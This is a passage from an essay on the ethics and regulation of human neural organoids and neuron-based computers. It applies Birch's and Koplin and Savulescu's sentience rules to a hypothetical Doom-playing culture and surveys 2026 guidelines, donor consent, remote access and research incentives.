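The medical case for organoids is strong. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics describes how researchers studying Timothy syndrome, a rare genetic disorder, used fused organoids to discover that developing neurons were migrating abnormally. They then found a drug that restored normal migration in the tissue, and it is undergoing safety tests in animals before clinical trials. Nobody can observe this abnormal migration in a fetus, so a ban on fused organoids could have prevented the discovery.

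Birch and Browning reply that people could make the same objection to any regulation of animal research, where most find it unpersuasive. Regulation allows an experiment to go ahead if its benefits justify the harm. This is a good answer to fears of a ban, but a licensing system also takes time and money. Representatives of the bioscience sector made this argument against European protection for crabs and lobsters in research. Birch responds that governments should make licensing procedures more efficient for all protected animals.

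He also warns against stricter rules for organoids than for animals with similar or stronger evidence of sentience, because these could push researchers back to using mice. Żuradzki (2021), in *Against the Precautionary Approach to Moral Status*, draws a more general challenge from debates about how to act when the right moral theory is uncertain. Researchers can at least use new evidence to adjust their caution about whether an organoid feels pain, but they can't do this for caution about whether human origin matters, which could end up protecting every human cell line.

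The brainstem rule could also be too permissive. If electrical stimulation can take over the brainstem's role in activating the cortex, tissue might be conscious without sleep-wake cycles. Birch allows for this by making his rule sufficient for candidacy but not necessary. But a laboratory that treated it as a complete test could miss a conscious organoid.

### A laboratory with 200,000 neurons

Suppose a laboratory connects a flat culture of 200,000 human neurons, about as many as in the CL1 that played Doom, to a game and uses the same feedback as DishBrain. Each miss takes up eight seconds, including four seconds of random pulses, so a 20-minute session can include at most 150 misses and ten minutes of random pulses.

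The table applies the three rules to this laboratory and to versions with other tissue.

| System playing the game | Fetal-age rule | Credible-theory rule | Brainstem rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat culture | Ordinary tissue rules | No animal-research licence | Not triggered |
| Organoid of the cortex | Extra limits if comparable to a fetal brain at 20 weeks | Licence if it has a recognisable subplate | Not triggered |
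| Organoid with a working midbrain and sleep-wake cycles | Extra limits if comparable to a fetal brain at 20 weeks | Licence | Ethical review, or a ban on this type |
| A thousand separate flat cultures | Same as for one | Same as for one | Same as for one |

None of the rules would stop the laboratory from using the flat culture. The game lets the culture interact with its surroundings, but Koplin and Savulescu's third level is for mature organoids that could develop advanced abilities, and a thin sheet of randomly connected cells is unlikely to qualify.

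The fetal-age rule is hard to apply to cortical organoids. Harvard's five-year-old organoids had gene activity past the stage of a 20-week fetus but lacked the complete layers of a cortex. Koplin and Savulescu compare structure, so such an organoid might fall below their threshold despite its age. A laboratory that compared gene activity instead would place it above the threshold.

If the organoid qualified as possibly conscious, the laboratory would have to justify the random pulses. It could first test whether weaker or shorter pulses produce the same learning. Sending no pulses after a miss would be gentler, but DishBrain's cultures learned less that way. Anaesthetic, which Koplin and Savulescu suggest for painful experiments, would probably suppress the activity that the game depends on. The experiment's purpose would also matter, because a test of how a drug affects learning could justify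 more risk than a demonstration that neurons can play Doom.

Running a thousand cultures does not make each one more likely to be sentient. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance is 1 in 10,000. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one of a thousand was sentient would be

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or nearly 10 per cent. But cultures made in the same way are probably either all sentient or all not, so the probability stays close to 1 in 10,000. In that unlikely case, however, all thousand would be sentient. The expected number of sentient cultures is 0.1 either way, a thousand times the figure for a single culture.

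A rule with a fixed threshold ignores this difference, so scale is a better reason for research than for immediate protection. One study of the tissue could inform decisions about every unit. Scale could also support making the culture an investigation priority, although Birch's definition requires a plausible prospect that the research would show that the culture is a sentience candidate.

### Guidelines and law in 2026

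No country covered by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' review has a law specifically for neural organoids. In Britain, the Human Tissue Act 2004 covers cells taken from a donor but excludes material created outside the body, such as stem cell lines and the neurons grown from them. The UK Stem Cell Bank reviews projects that use its embryonic stem cell lines, but projects that use lines made from adult cells, like those in the CL1, do not need its approval.

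According to the 2025 guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research, which are not legally binding, there is no current evidence of consciousness or pain in organoids, but researchers should watch for ethical problems as the tissue matures or when they combine several organoids. In the United States, organoids made from reprogrammed adult cells are largely unregulated at the federal level, and privately funded work is not subject to the conditions attached to public money. Germany tightly restricts embryonic stem cells but does not apply those restrictions to reprogrammed cells.

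China has gone furthest, with April 2025 guidelines that call for specialised ethics committees and for monitoring organoids for signs of consciousness using electrical recordings and other biological markers. According to a commentary on the guidelines, they do not yet set numerical thresholds, so a committee could collect these recordings without knowing which result should stop an experiment.

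The Nuffield Council on Bioethics concluded that a British law on neural organoids would be premature. It recommended that regulators, funders, tissue banks and journal editors together write guidance that defines sentience and lists features that should trigger closer review. It also recommended that universities and companies log every neural organoid project. These records would at least show how the field is changing, which nobody can currently track.

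In November 2025, neuroscientists, ethicists and lawyers called in *Science* for a continuing international process to monitor and guide the field. According to Braingeneers' *The need for a global effort to attend to human neural organoid* (2025), the process would collect information, encourage discussion of ethics and policy, and offer guidance. These tasks are advisory, so the process could not by itself license a company or stop an experiment.

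### What donors agree to

Donors usually give generic consent, which allows many kinds of future research. A consent form might say only that the tissue "may be used to create cell lines". These lines can last indefinitely, so a donor may have consented long before anyone sold computers containing human neurons. Donors may be unable to withdraw consent once a laboratory has made a cell line.

Henry Greely, a bioethicist at Stanford University, warns in The Scientist's *Human neural organoid research needs better regulation* that people could lose trust in science if they discover that researchers used their cells in ways they find frightening or immoral. The article gives a hybrid biocomputer as one example. Under dynamic consent, which China's guidelines recommend, researchers go back to donors when the work takes an unexpected direction. This gives donors more control but costs more, and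 some donors would rather not hear from researchers again.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommends that consent forms mention realistically foreseeable uses in neural organoids and similar models. Its list of topics that donors may find especially important includes commercial use and animal research but not computing. Companies already sell access to living neurons, so new forms could easily mention computing. Even a donor's fully informed consent would not make the tissue's suffering acceptable if the tissue became sentient.

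### Data centres and remote users

Little of this oversight applies to people who use the biological data centres in Melbourne and Singapore. People can study the neurons in Melbourne over the internet, according to Arab News' *Australian researchers teach brain cells to play ‘Doom’* (2026). The person who designs an experiment may therefore never handle the cells, and may live in a different country from both the cells and the donor.

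Rules about tissue mainly govern people who collect, store or transfer it. Koplin and Savulescu found that Australia's national statement on human research protected donors but did not consider the well-being of organoids. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics wants British tissue banks to refuse requests from abroad if the intended use would breach British law or ethical standards. Such refusals would not stop someone in London from sending pulses to neurons already in Melbourne or Singapore. The Council's proposed project log could include a university researcher who did this, but not a hobbyist with no institution.

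FinalSpark charges about $1,000 a month for remote access and does not require users to say what they intend to do. Private companies may have no established ethics review. But every pulse passes through the provider's equipment, so the provider could limit the strength of pulses, keep records and ask users to explain unusual experiments.

Birch has proposed licensing companies whose work creates even a small risk of artificial sentience. To get a licence, a company would have to sign up to a code of good practice that includes transparency. The proposal is for artificial intelligence, and he treats organoids separately, but it would suit a company that combines neurons with software. The main difficulty would be deciding which risks are too remote to justify requiring a licence, since the flat cultures now in use do not meet his test for a sentience candidate.

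### The incentive problem

Greely (2018) described disease researchers' search for substitutes for living human brains that lack the brains' "inconvenient moral status". A better model of the brain is more useful for this research but also more likely to share the features that make experiments on people unacceptable.

Engineers who build computers from living neurons want tissue that lives longer, learns faster, contains specialised regions and responds to a rich environment. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, factors that could make sentience more likely include greater biological complexity and connection to a computer that lets the tissue interact with the outside world. A company that builds a more capable organoid might therefore also create a stronger reason to restrict its use.

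This conflict would be hardest to avoid if only living tissue could provide some valuable capacity. Koplin and Savulescu allow the use of possibly conscious organoids only when non-sentient material cannot achieve the same goal. Pong and simple grid tasks do not meet this condition, because an ordinary program can do them. If a task did require living tissue, the company would meet the condition just as the tissue became more like a brain. It could then justify using tissue that might be sentient by claiming that silicon cannot do the job.

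Engineers might avoid this conflict by improving learning without adding the structures that produce pain or pleasure. A company could follow the letter of a rule while evading its purpose, for example by building a complex organoid that never shows sleep-wake cycles. Regulators would therefore need to review the whole design, including the electronics that control the tissue's activity.

Supporters of organoid research reply that human tissue could replace animal experiments. Researchers could screen drugs on organoids first and test fewer of them on animals. This could reduce suffering even if the organoids had a small chance of being sentient, because there is much stronger evidence that mice are. But in the Species Unite interview *Jonathan Birch*, Birch warns that using a sentient organoid would only replace one sentient being with another.

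Organoids also only partly replace the use of animals. Many laboratories grow them in Matrigel, a gel made from mouse tumour cells. By the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' figures, one mouse supplies enough for 64 to 192 organoids, so a thousand organoids would require about 5 to 16 mice. Transplanting human organoids into animals' brains, which helps the tissue mature, could further increase demand for laboratory animals.

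The reply is strongest when a CL1 tests a drug that researchers would otherwise give to an animal. When a CL1 plays Doom, it replaces an ordinary computer, so it spares no animal and adds whatever risk there is that the neurons can suffer.
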